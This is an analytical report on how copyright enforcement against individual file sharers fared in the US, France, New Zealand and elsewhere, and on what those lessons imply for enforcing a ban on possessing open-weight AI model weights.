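The survey showed no substantial deterrent effect. People who knew more about the law and about other sources of pirated files tended to use sources Hadopi did not monitor. According to the study, the system might start to deter people once many had received their first warnings and faced a real penalty the next time.

The survey relied on self-reports of illegal behaviour and questioned people only once, so it could not compare the same people before and after the law. The causation between knowing about the law and using unmonitored sources may also be reversed, since committed pirates have more reason to learn about the law and how to avoid it.

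The survey and the iTunes study mostly test different claims, though their findings seem to contradict each other. Danaher and colleagues measured purchases in the two years after the law became well known, while Arnold and colleagues asked whether fear of detection reduced copying. They accept that sales may have risen, but attribute this to publicity that taught people about copyright and legal shops. In their view, the law may have led some people to buy more without scaring them into copying less.

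Other evidence suggests that French users changed how they copied more than how much. Researchers at the University of Rennes telephoned 2,000 people in late 2009, before the first warnings, and found that infringement had risen by 3 percent overall and that users had moved from peer-to-peer networks to streaming and to sites that store files for download. A 3 percent change in a survey of that size could easily be chance, but the shift between methods matches the increase in streaming and encrypted traffic that France Telecom, then the largest French provider, reportedly noticed. In 2013 a review commissioned by the French government concluded that if peer-to-peer copying had fallen, users had mainly moved to other illegal sources rather than legal ones.

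### Other countries with warning systems

Giblin also examined evidence from New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Ireland and the United States. She called the evidence that such systems reduce infringement "extraordinarily thin". The best of it came from New Zealand.

New Zealand's law let rights holders take a subscriber to a tribunal after three notices. Researchers at the University of Waikato measured traffic at one internet provider and found that peer-to-peer traffic, and the number of people producing it, fell by at least half when the law took effect. These measurements did not depend on people's honesty, as a survey would. A year later, peer-to-peer traffic had recovered somewhat but was still well below its earlier level.

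By then, encrypted web traffic had grown enormously. The researchers thought that many users had started renting seedboxes, servers abroad that download files for them. Users then copy the files home over an encrypted connection, so a monitoring firm sees only the server's address. The researchers warned that they had studied a single provider and could not say whether the law had caused the changes. They also had no comparison with other countries. Even so, a drop by half when the law took effect is hard to explain by general trends alone.

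IFPI credited South Korea's enforcement programme with helping the country's music market grow by 65 percent between 2007 and 2011. But South Korea had introduced several anti-piracy measures at once, legal services were expanding, and Korean pop music was becoming popular abroad. Nobody had separated the effect of the warnings from other causes. Giblin found no plausible evidence of reduced infringement in Taiwan or Ireland, and the American alert system was only six months old when she wrote.

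IPI, an American think tank, accused Giblin of bias because she had opposed New Zealand's scheme before she evaluated it. She had indeed written an article on why the scheme was unlikely to work. That is a reason to check her interpretations, such as her model of French warnings, but most of her review traces published claims to their sources, and readers can repeat that work.

*Copyright Professors and Economists* (Hughes and Smith, 2024) covers 35 peer-reviewed studies of how infringement affects legal sales. Danaher and colleagues had already written that nearly all academic studies of the question found that piracy reduces sales. Such studies make it plausible that a real fall in copying would raise sales, but they do not test whether lawsuits or warnings reduce copying.

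### Which effects faded

The studies differ on how long the effects lasted, partly because some of them ended too early to tell.

| Programme | Did people share less? | Did they buy more? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lawsuits | Yes at first, on Kazaa and in surveys | Not measured | Use of the networks grew again after 2003 |
| Swedish law | Probably, since traffic fell 16% | Yes, music sales rose 36% | About six months |
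| French law | No substantial effect in the 2012 survey | Probably, by 22 to 25% on iTunes | At least two years, perhaps shrinking |
| New Zealand law | Yes, at one provider | Not measured | Partly reversed within a year |

France is the exception, because its sales gain was still there when the data ended. In their working paper, Danaher and colleagues suggested that a national law combined with education may work for longer than a few highly publicised lawsuits. But the gain began before Hadopi had educated or warned anyone, and its persistence could also mean that something other than the law was raising French sales.

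Sudden falls followed by recoveries are to be expected if people first reacted to news of a threat and later learned how small the risk was, even if the chance of being caught stayed the same. An American who had heard about the lawsuits in 2003 and by 2005 knew nobody the labels had sued had good reason to worry less.

Three kinds of user hardly responded to enforcement. The first were persistent sharers who ignored repeated warnings, such as Joel Tenenbaum and the French subscribers with more than 100 reports. The American film industry complained about this group when the alert system closed. The second switched to streaming, seedboxes or file-hosting sites, where the warning systems could not reach them. The third had never faced enforcement because they copied discs for friends or downloaded without uploading.

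The studies also did not measure the copies people already had, only the files users offered, network traffic and the songs shops sold. A person who responded to a lawsuit by closing the shared folder but keeping every song in it would have counted as a success for enforcement in the Kazaa data.

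## Why the public objected and why programmes ended

Enforcement against individuals was unpopular with people who copied music and with many who did not. *Copyright Alert Enforcement* (Depoorter and Van Hiel, 2015) cites a FindLaw survey which found that most Americans thought the music industry should not sue people who downloaded music illegally.

### What people objected to

Many critics objected first to the size of the penalties. Apple sold songs for 99 cents, while one jury set Thomas-Rasset's damages at $80,000 per song. Richard Marx, whose music she had shared, said he was ashamed to be linked to the case, and the musician Moby called for the RIAA to disband. Supporters raised money online to help defendants pay.

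The choice of defendants also seemed arbitrary. When the labels withdrew their mistaken suit against Sarah Ward, an RIAA spokesperson said, "When you go fishing with a driftnet, sometimes you catch a dolphin." The first 261 defendants included Brianna Lahara, a 12-year-old who lived in public housing in New York. According to EFF, she had to apologise publicly and pay $2,000.

The labels looked for people who offered many songs, but an IP address does not reveal a person's age, income or health, so they learned whom they had targeted only after the internet provider identified the subscriber. They could then have dropped their claims against the most sympathetic defendants, but they often kept pressing for payment. EFF reports that when Cassi Hunt, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said she was already in debt, an RIAA representative suggested she leave university to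 pay the settlement.

People also objected to paying for what someone else had done. Tammy Lafky, a sugar mill worker in Minnesota, faced more than $500,000 in penalties because her teenage daughter had downloaded music. The labels offered to settle for $4,000, nearly a fifth of the $21,000 she earned a year. The French and American warning systems later generally held subscribers responsible for file sharing by their households, though with much smaller penalties.

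Monitoring caused a different kind of resentment. The American alert system kept subscribers' names from rights holders, so its designers believed it protected privacy. Depoorter and Van Hiel argue that the feeling of being watched can also harm people, even if nobody misuses the information. An alert may be especially unsettling when it comes from the internet provider, which carries all of a household's online activity.

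Techdirt's *RIAA Defends Lawsuit Spending* argued that artists saw very little of the money. A reader who said he audited music royalties replied that some had reached them, but that the labels had found ways to keep the artists' share small.

### Experiments on backlash

Ben Depoorter, a law professor, and his co-authors found that stricter enforcement strengthened experienced file sharers' belief that sharing should be legal, and that this led to more downloading whenever enforcement lapsed. Severe penalties did not have this effect on people who had never shared files. *Norms and Enforcement* (Depoorter and Vanneste, 2006) argued that lawsuits could not both frighten file sharers and persuade them that copyright was fair.

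*Copyright Backlash* (Depoorter, Van Hiel and Vanneste, 2011) surveyed 404 students who had all downloaded illegally. Severe penalties deterred them modestly but increased hostility to copyright among those who downloaded most. The paper compares copyright enforcement with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. It argues that when an offence is very common, only harsh enforcement can deter it, and harsh enforcement destroys support for the law.

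Depoorter and Van Hiel then compared several kinds of enforcement. They questioned 455 students between 2011 and 2015, anonymously and without telling them in advance. They randomly gave each student a newspaper clipping about one of the following:

- the labels' lawsuits and settlement letters;
- the $1.5 million verdict against Thomas-Rasset;
- the Copyright Alert System;
- a mass lawsuit against 23,000 BitTorrent users by a firm that sued for profit.

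Students read randomly assigned clippings, so differences between the groups' answers probably came from the clippings. The students then said how much they would download if a new program cut their risk of being caught to 1 in 100 million.

The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), where 5 is neutral. The researchers scored the first three statements in the opposite direction, so the table reverses those scores.

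| Clipping | The industry's policy is unjust and disproportionate | It conflicts with my sense of justice | Legislators should create more balanced rules | Because of past enforcement, I will download more once I am safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million verdict | 5.9 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Lawsuits for profit | 5.4 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Labels' lawsuits | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Alert system | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

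Students reacted worst to the verdict and to lawsuits for profit. They disliked the alert system about as much as the lawsuits it had replaced, although its penalties were far milder. Depoorter and Van Hiel say that the alerts seemed more unjust to students than the lawsuits, but their scores show a slightly milder reaction to the alerts on that question. The alerts did slightly worse than the lawsuits on the other two statements about policy.

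The study attributes the alerts' poor showing to privacy worries. This is possible, but none of the statements it lists mentioned privacy. The clipping also said that providers might cut off customers' broadband, a penalty the contract never required, so the students may have been judging a harsher system than the real one.

The evidence for backlash is weaker than the article's title and tone suggest. On average, students mildly disagreed that the labels' lawsuits were unjust. In every group, they disagreed on average that past enforcement would make them download more. Harsher enforcement weakened this disagreement by less than one point on a nine-point scale. All these answers concern intentions in an imaginary situation, and students who resent a record label may not act on it.

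Other experiments have had mixed results. Levin, Dato-On and Manolis (2007) found that severe threats seemed to make downloading less likely, and Feldman and Nadler (2005) found that penalties influenced how people perceived file sharing. In a more recent study, described in TechSpot's *Anti-piracy warnings have the opposite effect on men, new study says*, threatening messages cut women's intentions to pirate by more than half but raised men's by 18 percent. The people who most approved of piracy reacted most strongly against the threats.

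These results are compatible if the effect of a threat depends on what a person already believes. Miočević's *Consumers’ responses to opposing copyright enforcement regimes*, an experiment with 401 streaming users, likewise found that beliefs about piracy shaped emotional reactions to enforcement. A threat may discourage someone who is unsure about copying and make a frequent copier more determined. The labels aimed their lawsuits at frequent copiers.

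### What the publicity taught

The labels told their critics that the purpose of the lawsuits was publicity. Some academics agreed that the bad press would do little harm. Depoorter and Van Hiel cite the law professor Justin Hughes, who argued in 2005 that suing students was unlikely to backfire because the public did not associate the RIAA with particular record labels.

The publicity made people aware of copyright law, as EFF, the campaign's main opponent, conceded. But teenagers learned only part of the message. In a 2006 Los Angeles Times poll cited by EFF, 69 percent of those aged 12 to 17 believed it was legal to copy their own discs for friends.

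The Center for Copyright Information claimed that the alert system was also changing attitudes. In its survey, 62 percent of respondents said it was never acceptable to infringe copyright, and most said they would stop after an alert. Respondents may have given the answers they thought the Center wanted, because it was the body sending the alerts.

Depoorter and Van Hiel's students, by contrast, rated illegal downloading 4.08 in 2014 on a scale where 9 meant "very immoral", compared with 4.86 among students in 2003. They expected almost no disapproval from friends, at 2.01 out of 9. Different students answered each time, so the fall may partly reflect differences between the groups. But there is no sign in these figures that ten years of enforcement had made downloading seem more wrong to the group the labels targeted most.

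Alerts may have been better at making the risk seem real. Only 7 of the 107 students in the 2014 survey had received one. Three of those seven (about 42 percent) put the chance of being caught at 1 in 100, compared with 8 percent of the others. The sample is too small to prove anything, but the result is plausible because people judge risks partly by their own experience.

Press coverage of the lawsuits also faded. EFF observed that the stories moved from the front pages to the back pages and then disappeared. The labels needed each new round of lawsuits to frighten people who had read about the earlier ones, but newspapers had less reason each time to report it.

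### The Pirate parties

In Europe, some opponents of copyright enforcement formed political parties. Rick Falkvinge founded the Swedish Pirate Party in January 2006 to reform copyright, abolish patents and protect privacy. That May, police seized the servers of The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site that helped people find BitTorrent files, and the party's membership grew quickly afterwards.

The party won only 0.6 percent of the vote in the Swedish general election that autumn. Its support grew after April 2009, when Sweden's law on identifying file sharers took effect and, two weeks later, a court convicted the four men behind The Pirate Bay. In June the party won 7.1 percent of the Swedish vote for the European Parliament and one seat, and it later gained a second.

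Similar parties formed in other countries. The German party won 8.9 percent of the vote in the 2011 Berlin state election, Iceland's won 14.5 percent in the 2016 national election, and the Czech party won 10.8 percent in 2017. The Swedish party lost its seats in the European Parliament in 2014, and Iceland's party lost all its seats in 2024.

The Pirate parties are evidence that copyright enforcement could affect how people voted, but not that voters were reacting mainly to action against individual file sharers. The Pirate Bay's operators were not ordinary users, and Swedes were also angry about a 2008 law that let a state agency intercept communications crossing the border. The Icelandic and Czech parties won most of their support later, on issues such as transparency and corruption. The United States, where record labels pursued the most people, never had a significant Pirate party, though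 its voting system makes it hard for any small party to win seats.

### Cost, courts and politics

Public hostility did not directly end the American lawsuits. The labels got their worst publicity in the first weeks, when they sued a 12-year-old, but they kept suing people for almost five more years. There are five more specific explanations for why the programmes ended, and each fits some programmes better than others.

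Cost is a good explanation for the end of the American lawsuits. The labels spent more than they recovered, and got less for the money as the publicity faded. EFF reports that a Sony executive called the litigation a "money pit" and that EMI, one of the four largest labels, threatened to cut almost all its funding for the industry's international trade group. Cost is a poor explanation for the end of the Copyright Alert System, since about $3 million a year was a small sum for the film and music industries and the largest internet providers. It doesn't explain the French case either, because the state kept paying despite the losses.

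*Is Online Copyright Enforcement Scalable?* (Bridy, 2011) raised the related problem that a procedure suited to a few cases may fail when applied to very many. In the United States, for example, the lawsuits imposed large costs on few people, while the alert system reached far more households with much milder penalties. No programme cheaply imposed serious penalties on many people.

Court rulings usually changed a programme without ending it. The Verizon decision of December 2003 took away the labels' cheapest way to get file sharers' names, but they filed 5,460 lawsuits the following year. Judge Davis threw out the first verdict against Thomas-Rasset in September 2008, a month after the labels stopped filing new cases, so his ruling cannot have caused them to stop. Less dramatic rulings, such as the refusals of default judgments in 2007, may have contributed. France is the clearest example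 of courts stopping part of a programme. They struck out the agency's power to disconnect users in 2009 and halted the programme's last stage over privacy in 2026.

Politicians in the United States mostly supported enforcement. In 2008 Congress required universities to make plans against illegal file sharing, and the Obama administration endorsed the alert system. Congress ignored Davis's plea to lower the penalties.

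Political resistance mattered more elsewhere. New Zealand's government withdrew a planned rule on disconnecting repeat infringers in 2009, after protesters blacked out their websites and profile pictures. That November, the European Union adopted a rule that member states could restrict a person's internet access only after a fair and impartial procedure. France repealed the penalty of disconnection for gross negligence in 2013. These decisions made penalties milder, but the warnings continued.

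### Internet providers

Every warning system needed internet providers, which had little to gain from taking part. They had to look up accounts, answer angry calls and risk losing customers. Rights holders wanted them to do much more. Giblin quotes IFPI, which claimed in 2007 that disconnecting serious offenders was "the easiest and most practical response to illegal file-sharing".

Few providers agreed to this voluntarily. The American ones signed a contract that did not require them to close any account. Eircom, then Ireland's largest provider, agreed to disconnect customers only to settle a lawsuit by the record labels. In Britain, BT and TalkTalk went to court to stop a law that would have made them send warnings.

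Providers' reluctance therefore explains well why the warning systems were mild and why the American one was easy to abandon. It explains less about the American lawsuits, since providers usually supplied names once a judge ordered them to, and the labels stopped suing in 2008 partly because they hoped providers would cooperate more.

### Legal streaming

File sharing first spread when people had few legal ways to get music online. A subscription service offers millions of songs for a fixed monthly price, which removes much of the reason to copy them. EFF proposed a similar arrangement in 2008, in which people would pay perhaps $5 a month to share any music they liked.

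There is good evidence that the availability of legal sources affects piracy. In December 2007 the American television network NBC removed its programmes from iTunes. Danaher, Smith and two colleagues compared NBC with other networks and estimated that piracy of its programmes rose by about 11 percent. La Quadrature du Net attributes changes in piracy largely to the availability and quality of legal services, though it was campaigning against enforcement at the time.

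But streaming came too late to explain the end of the American lawsuits. Spotify did not open in the United States until July 2011, almost three years after the labels stopped filing new cases. Legal downloads were already available, but IFPI estimated in January 2008 that people made 20 unauthorised downloads for every one they bought.

The growth of streaming fits the end of the alert system much better. American recorded music revenue grew by about 11 percent in 2016, and streaming supplied roughly half of the total. The alert system closed in January 2017. By then the labels had less reason to pay for warnings, and people who copied films were moving to illegal streaming sites that the system could not monitor. The parties did not give streaming as their reason, so the connection is inferred from the dates.

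Legal services also did not fully replace copying. In Depoorter and Van Hiel's 2014 survey, 88 of 95 students who downloaded illegally also got music or films from legal sources. The following year, 98 percent of students used licensed streaming, and 42 percent of those also used unlicensed sites. Some wanted material their subscriptions lacked. *Game of Thrones*, which HBO did not license to Netflix, was the most pirated television series in the United States for three years. TechSpot reports that piracy has been rising again since the start of 2021, when legal streaming was already widespread.

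Legal streaming therefore explains why the labels did not need to resume their lawsuits better than it explains why they stopped.

### Five other countries

Other countries tried the same approach with different laws, which helps to separate the causes.

| Country | What the scheme threatened | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A 2010 law provided for warnings, with slower or suspended connections possible later | Never took effect; providers sent voluntary warnings without penalties from 2017 to 2019 |
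| New Zealand | Under a 2011 law, three notices, then a tribunal award of up to NZ$15,000 | Still law, but rights holders rarely use it |
| Ireland | Warnings and disconnection, through a private settlement in 2009 and a court order in 2015 | Appeal court upheld the order in 2016; current use unclear |
| South Korea | Under a 2009 law, warnings, then suspension of a user's account for up to six months | Still in force |
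| Japan | No compulsory warnings; criminal penalties for some illegal downloading since 2012 | Still in force; police mainly arrest uploaders |

The British scheme never took effect. The courts upheld the law, rejecting almost all of BT and TalkTalk's case in 2011 and again on appeal in 2012, but delays and disputes over who should pay continued until the government backed a voluntary scheme instead.

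In New Zealand, the price of a notice was decisive. Rights holders had to pay the internet provider NZ$25 for each notice and needed three before they could go to a tribunal, which often awarded only a few hundred dollars. The film industry thought the fee was too high and did not use the system. The music industry brought some cases and then largely stopped.

In Ireland, the labels won in court, but they had to bring in each provider separately, through years of litigation. The data protection regulator ordered Eircom to stop its programme in 2011, and the Supreme Court did not side with the labels until 2013. They won an order against a second provider, UPC, only in 2015.

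South Korea's scheme faced fewer of these obstacles and survived. The culture ministry can order a service, such as a file storage site, to suspend a user's account, but the user keeps their internet connection. This penalty is narrower than the disconnection that provoked protests in Europe and New Zealand, and the state pays much of the cost.

### Which explanation fits best

The best general explanation is that programmes ended or fell into disuse when those who had to pay for them or carry them out gained too little from continuing. American labels lost money on their lawsuits, British and American internet providers had to discipline their own customers for someone else's benefit, and New Zealand rights holders paid for notices that brought in little. The schemes in France and South Korea lasted longer because public agencies ran them and did not need to earn back their costs.

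Public hostility affected the programmes mostly by helping to persuade governments and companies to choose milder penalties. Milder penalties gave persistent file sharers less to fear and rights holders less reason to keep paying for the programmes. Legal streaming then made the remaining programmes less urgent.

France only partly fits this pattern. Its warnings declined because people stopped using peer-to-peer networks, but the last stage ended because associations won a privacy case.

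The American music and film industries have mostly abandoned their own campaigns against individuals, but the common claim that enforcement has been "mostly abandoned" is less true in general. Of the eight national programmes compared here, only the two American ones and Britain's voluntary warnings have clearly ended. French subscribers can still receive the first two warnings, and Japan can still prosecute people who download illegally. Profit-making lawsuits and letters also continue, including those from Strike 3 in the United States and from law firms in Germany. Japanese internet providers have reported a surge in requests for the names of BitTorrent users in recent years, many of them from makers of adult films.

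## The same steps applied to people who hold model weights

Suppose a government banned possession of an open-weight model that many people had already downloaded. To enforce the ban against individuals, it would, like the record labels, have to find people who have the file, learn their names, bring cases against them and impose penalties that persuade others to delete their copies. Most of these steps are harder with model weights than with music, mainly because a person can use a model for years without offering it to anyone else.

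### What each way of getting a model reveals

BitTorrent exposes people who download a model just as it exposes people who download a film. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model that it gave only to researchers it approved case by case. Within about a week someone posted a link to it on the message board 4chan, and it was soon available through several torrents, as CyberScoop reported. Futurism thought the leaker was most likely someone Meta had given early access, which narrowed the search. Meta's list of approved researchers could not help it identify the people who downloaded the torrents afterwards.

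A monitoring firm could have joined those swarms and recorded the addresses, but Meta's known legal notices went to websites. On 20 March 2023, OpSec Online sent the code-sharing site GitHub a notice on Meta's behalf about a project that helped people download LLaMA. In the notice, which GitHub published (Meta, 2023), OpSec alleged that most copies of the project infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them. OpSec asked GitHub to act against the account holder and did not mention the people who had downloaded the model. According to Vice, the head of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, also warned his users not to upload the weights.

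Meta probably had the means to go after downloaders. The Danish firm DtecNet tracked BitTorrent users for the music and film industries, according to TorrentFreak's *Leading Anti-Piracy Outfit Sold To US Fraud and Brand Protection Firm*. MarkMonitor bought DtecNet (Prince, 2010, *MarkMonitor Acquires DtecNet to Fight Piracy*), and ten years later OpSec Security bought MarkMonitor's anti-piracy business (OpSec Security, 2020). If OpSec Online belongs to the same group, as its name suggests, Meta had hired a company with long experience of finding file sharers, but used it to write to a website.

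Most people who want an open-weight model download it from Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, rather than by torrent. They upload nothing, so outsiders can't see the download, but the site has its own records. Its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allows it to automatically record each visitor's IP address and the date and location of the session.

Developers can get some of this information. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that gives an organisation a log of every request for its models, with the time, country and region. The log replaces the account name, or the IP address if the person was not logged in, with a code. Hugging Face calls these codes non-reversible, but the company could presumably calculate the code for a suspect's account and search the log for it. The common type of IP address has only about 4.3 billion possible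 values, so anyone who knew exactly how the site produced the codes could calculate the code for every address, unless the method included a secret value.

It is unclear whether the site also keeps the original names. In an undated forum thread, *Analytics for model downloads*, James asked who was using his team's model. Someone who appeared to be on staff replied that, for privacy reasons, the site did not log which user downloaded which model. This is compatible with the newer service if the site stores only codes. A separate report shows organisations how much data each member downloaded, but not which files.

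Some developers "gate" a model, which means that people must share their username and email address before they can download it, as Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains. The developer then has a list of contacts without having to trace IP addresses. However, an email address may not reveal a real name, and one approved person can upload the model elsewhere without the gate.

Deleting a model from the site does not stop the copying either. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 within hours of releasing it because the company had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had copied and re-uploaded the model, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Anyone who downloaded one of those copies would appear only in the records of the site that hosted it.

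People can also pass a model to a friend on a drive, as they once did with burned CDs. At 100 megabytes per second, copying a 60-gigabyte model takes ten minutes, and nobody else learns of it.

Running the model on a computer without an internet connection produces no network traffic to trace. Even with a connection, the developer cannot access the user's data or control how they use the model, as Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* points out.

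| How someone gets or uses the model | Who can observe it | Closest equivalent in music and film |
|---|---|---|
| Torrent | Anyone who joins the swarm | Sharing a film on BitTorrent |
| Download from a hosting site | The site, and partly the developer | Download from a site that stores files |
| Copy on a drive | The two people involved | A burned CD |
| Use on an offline computer | Only people with access to the computer | Playing a song already downloaded |

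Investigators can sometimes discover a model through how someone used it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Such an investigation starts after an attack, so it can lead to punishment but cannot prevent that attack.

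### Downloads, file sizes and home computers

Nobody knows how many people have a copy of a popular model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models, counted 942.1 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026 and 476.0 million of Meta's Llama. Qwen was downloaded 153.6 million times in February 2026, more than double the combined total for the next eight major developers.

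These download counts are far larger than the number of people involved. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, which may be small settings files, even if the request only checks whether the file exists. A company's test system that loads a model every hour adds about 720 downloads a month. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used the site's internal data, with duplicates removed, because the public counts are less precise.

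Qwen would have had about 1.5 million users that February if each had generated 100 downloads, and about 154,000 if each had generated 1,000. People who got copies from torrents, drives and other websites would add to either figure. A government would therefore start without knowing, even to within a factor of ten, how many people it had to deter.

It would also have to decide which files counted as the banned model. Developers and hobbyists have published 151,448 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. *Open source AI project* describes a project by CNIL, the French data protection authority, to trace which models on the site derive from which others. The project uses the site's public database, so it cannot cover versions that people keep at home.

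A model's file size is roughly its number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) times the space each one takes. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Users can compress them to about 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

| Parameters | File at 16 bits | File at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the compressed file in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
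| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 33 GB | A laptop or desktop with 64 GB of shared memory |
| 2 trillion | 4,000 GB | 1,000 GB | A server, or several linked together |

Meta's Muse Glimmer is an example of the smallest size. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says it has 30 billion parameters and that Meta claims to have optimised it for what he wants from a local model. The largest LLaMA model of 2023 had 65 billion parameters. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), two trillion parameters is one of the thresholds in China's draft export controls, which would reportedly exempt weights that are already public.

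Finding a model that runs on a home computer takes little expertise. In 2026, Hugging Face introduced a filter that shows which models fit a particular computer, such as one with Apple's M4 Max chip, and visitors can use it without logging in (Hugging Face, 2026).

Very large models are easier to police, because most individuals would have to rent servers to run them. The cloud company would have the customer's account and payment details, which nobody had for a person playing music at home. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented servers could be one for the largest models, but they offer no control over a model that fits on a gaming computer.

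### From a download record to a person

If the government obtained IP addresses from a swarm or a hosting site, it would face most of the same sources of error as the record labels did, including out-of-date tracker lists and shared home connections. Deleted logs would be a particular problem if the ban came long after the model's release. Comcast's records, for example, go back only 180 days, so if the ban came a year after release, the government could not use them to identify the first downloaders.

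Model downloads add other sources of error. Many IP addresses belong to cloud services, universities or companies, where hundreds of people may share a system that fetches models automatically. The provider may be able to name the organisation but not the person.

The time of the download also matters less than it did for music. The labels had to show that somebody had copied or distributed a song at some point. To prove possession, the government would have to show that the person still had the model, and a download log doesn't record whether they later deleted it.

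Identifying the file can also be difficult. Investigators often recognise a file by its hash, a short code calculated from its contents, but compressing the weights or training them a little further changes the hash. Microsoft (2026), in an industry letter defending open-weight models, conceded that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". An expert could probably still recognise a lightly modified model by comparing its weights with the original's, but would first need access to the suspect's computer.

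To see how these errors combine, suppose a hosting site gives the government 1,000 addresses, half of which belong to home connections. If providers still have the logs for 80 percent of those 500, they supply 400 names. At the rates assumed in the earlier film example (98 percent for picking the right subscriber and 70 percent for the subscriber being the person responsible), about 274 of the 400 people named downloaded the model. If half of those 274 have since deleted it, 137 still have it, or about one in three of the people named.

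To find those 137, the police would have to examine computers in 400 homes, and in 263 of those homes the person named would not have the model. Judges might well refuse to issue search warrants on such evidence.

A government could copy the French duty to secure a connection, but fining a parent for a teenager's download would not remove the model from the teenager's computer.

### Who would bring the case

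Meta had an ordinary commercial reason to act over LLaMA in 2023, because it had not released the model to the public and claimed copyright in it. Lawyers dispute whether copyright protects model weights, since a computer sets the numbers during training.

Developers that release a model freely usually give up that claim against ordinary users. The common MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, copy, change and redistribute a work on simple conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81 percent of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters carry one of these licences, compared with 29 percent of American ones. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models of summer 2026, under the MIT licence, as Lawfare reported. Downloading it is not infringement, so nobody has grounds to sue the people who do.

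Developers that write their own licences keep more control. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that a project removed its modified Llama models after a legal notice from Meta. But Meta chose the Apache 2.0 licence for Muse Glimmer, so it could not make the same demand of anyone who met that licence's simple conditions.

Free release also removes the financial motive that keeps Strike 3 suing, because the developer has no statutory damages to claim. It loses no sale when someone copies the model and often wants as many users as possible, so it has no reason to help find the people who have copies.

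The state would have to pay instead, including for the monitoring that French rights holders paid for themselves. A large country could afford both warnings and court cases. Hadopi's warnings cost €6 to €7 each, so one round to a million people would cost at least €6 million. Court cases against 7,000 people, at the labels' cost of about $3,400 per person, would come to about $24 million.

With public funding, the programme also would not have to earn back its costs, which helped the French and South Korean schemes outlast the private ones. But officials would find it hard to show that the money was well spent. The labels could at least track their sales, whereas a government trying to prevent a rare disaster would usually see none with or without the programme.

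### The expected penalty for holding a model

Suppose the government pursued 7,000 holders of one model each year and fined each of them $3,500, roughly what the labels did. The expected penalty would deter people only if it outweighed what they gain from keeping the model. Assume that a free model saves its user $240 a year, the price of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription.

| People who hold the model | Chance of a penalty in a year | Expected penalty at $3,500 | Fine needed for an expected penalty of $240 |
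|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 14 | $245 | $3,429 |
| 1 million | 1 in 143 | $24.50 | $34,286 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,429 | $2.45 | $342,857 |

If 100,000 people held the weights, enforcement on the scale of the record labels' campaign would barely be enough. If a million did, the fine would have to be about the price of a new car, and if ten million did, it would have to be more than most people own.

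The table favors the government by assuming that every holder is equally likely to be caught. Someone who downloaded the model before the ban and never shares it has almost no chance of detection. File sharers could also avoid being caught by closing their shared folders, but this stopped them from supplying others, which was part of what the labels wanted, whereas someone who keeps a model private can still use it fully.

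Penalties would therefore fall mainly on people who download or upload the model after the ban. Enforcement could make the model harder to find and slow its spread, especially if hosting sites removed it. It would do little about existing copies.

The state could threaten prison, which a record label could not. That threat would matter to many people, but a prosecutor would need to prove possession beyond reasonable doubt and would run into the problems of identification sooner than a label did. Severe penalties for something many people regard as harmless might also provoke the kind of hostility that followed the verdicts against file sharers.

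### Many small losses or one disaster

The record labels and a government worried about AI would want different things from enforcement. Each illegal copy of a song cost the labels a small amount on average, so their losses rose roughly in line with the number of copies. If a third of file sharers had stopped, the labels would have recovered about a third of the loss, so a programme that most people ignored could still have been worthwhile.

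A government might restrict a model because one person could use it to cause a catastrophe, such as an epidemic started with an engineered virus. In that case, what matters is the chance that at least one holder does so. Suppose N people hold the model and each has the same independent chance q of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − q, and the chance that none of them does is that number multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

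1 − (1 − q)^N

If 100,000 people hold the weights (N) and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe (q), the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent. If enforcement persuades 30 percent of holders to delete their copies, that chance falls to 50 percent. If it persuades 90 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent, but no programme against file sharing seems to have achieved a reduction nearly that large. These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has measured q.

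| Holders before enforcement | Chance of catastrophe with no enforcement | After a 30% cut in holders | After a 90% cut in holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 50% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 99.995% | 99.9% | 63% |

Partial deterrence is nearly useless in the bottom row, because so many people still hold the model that somebody will almost certainly misuse it. But it works well in the top row, where cutting the number of holders by 30 percent cuts the risk by almost 30 percent. If each holder is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and there are not too many holders, every deletion reduces the risk by about the same amount. The common argument that a single remaining holder makes enforcement pointless is therefore too strong.

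The formula also counts ten catastrophes as no worse than one. If a million holders would cause ten catastrophes without enforcement, and enforcement prevents three, the chance of at least one hardly changes, but the world is much better off. The figures in the bottom row are the right measure only if the first catastrophe causes most of the damage.

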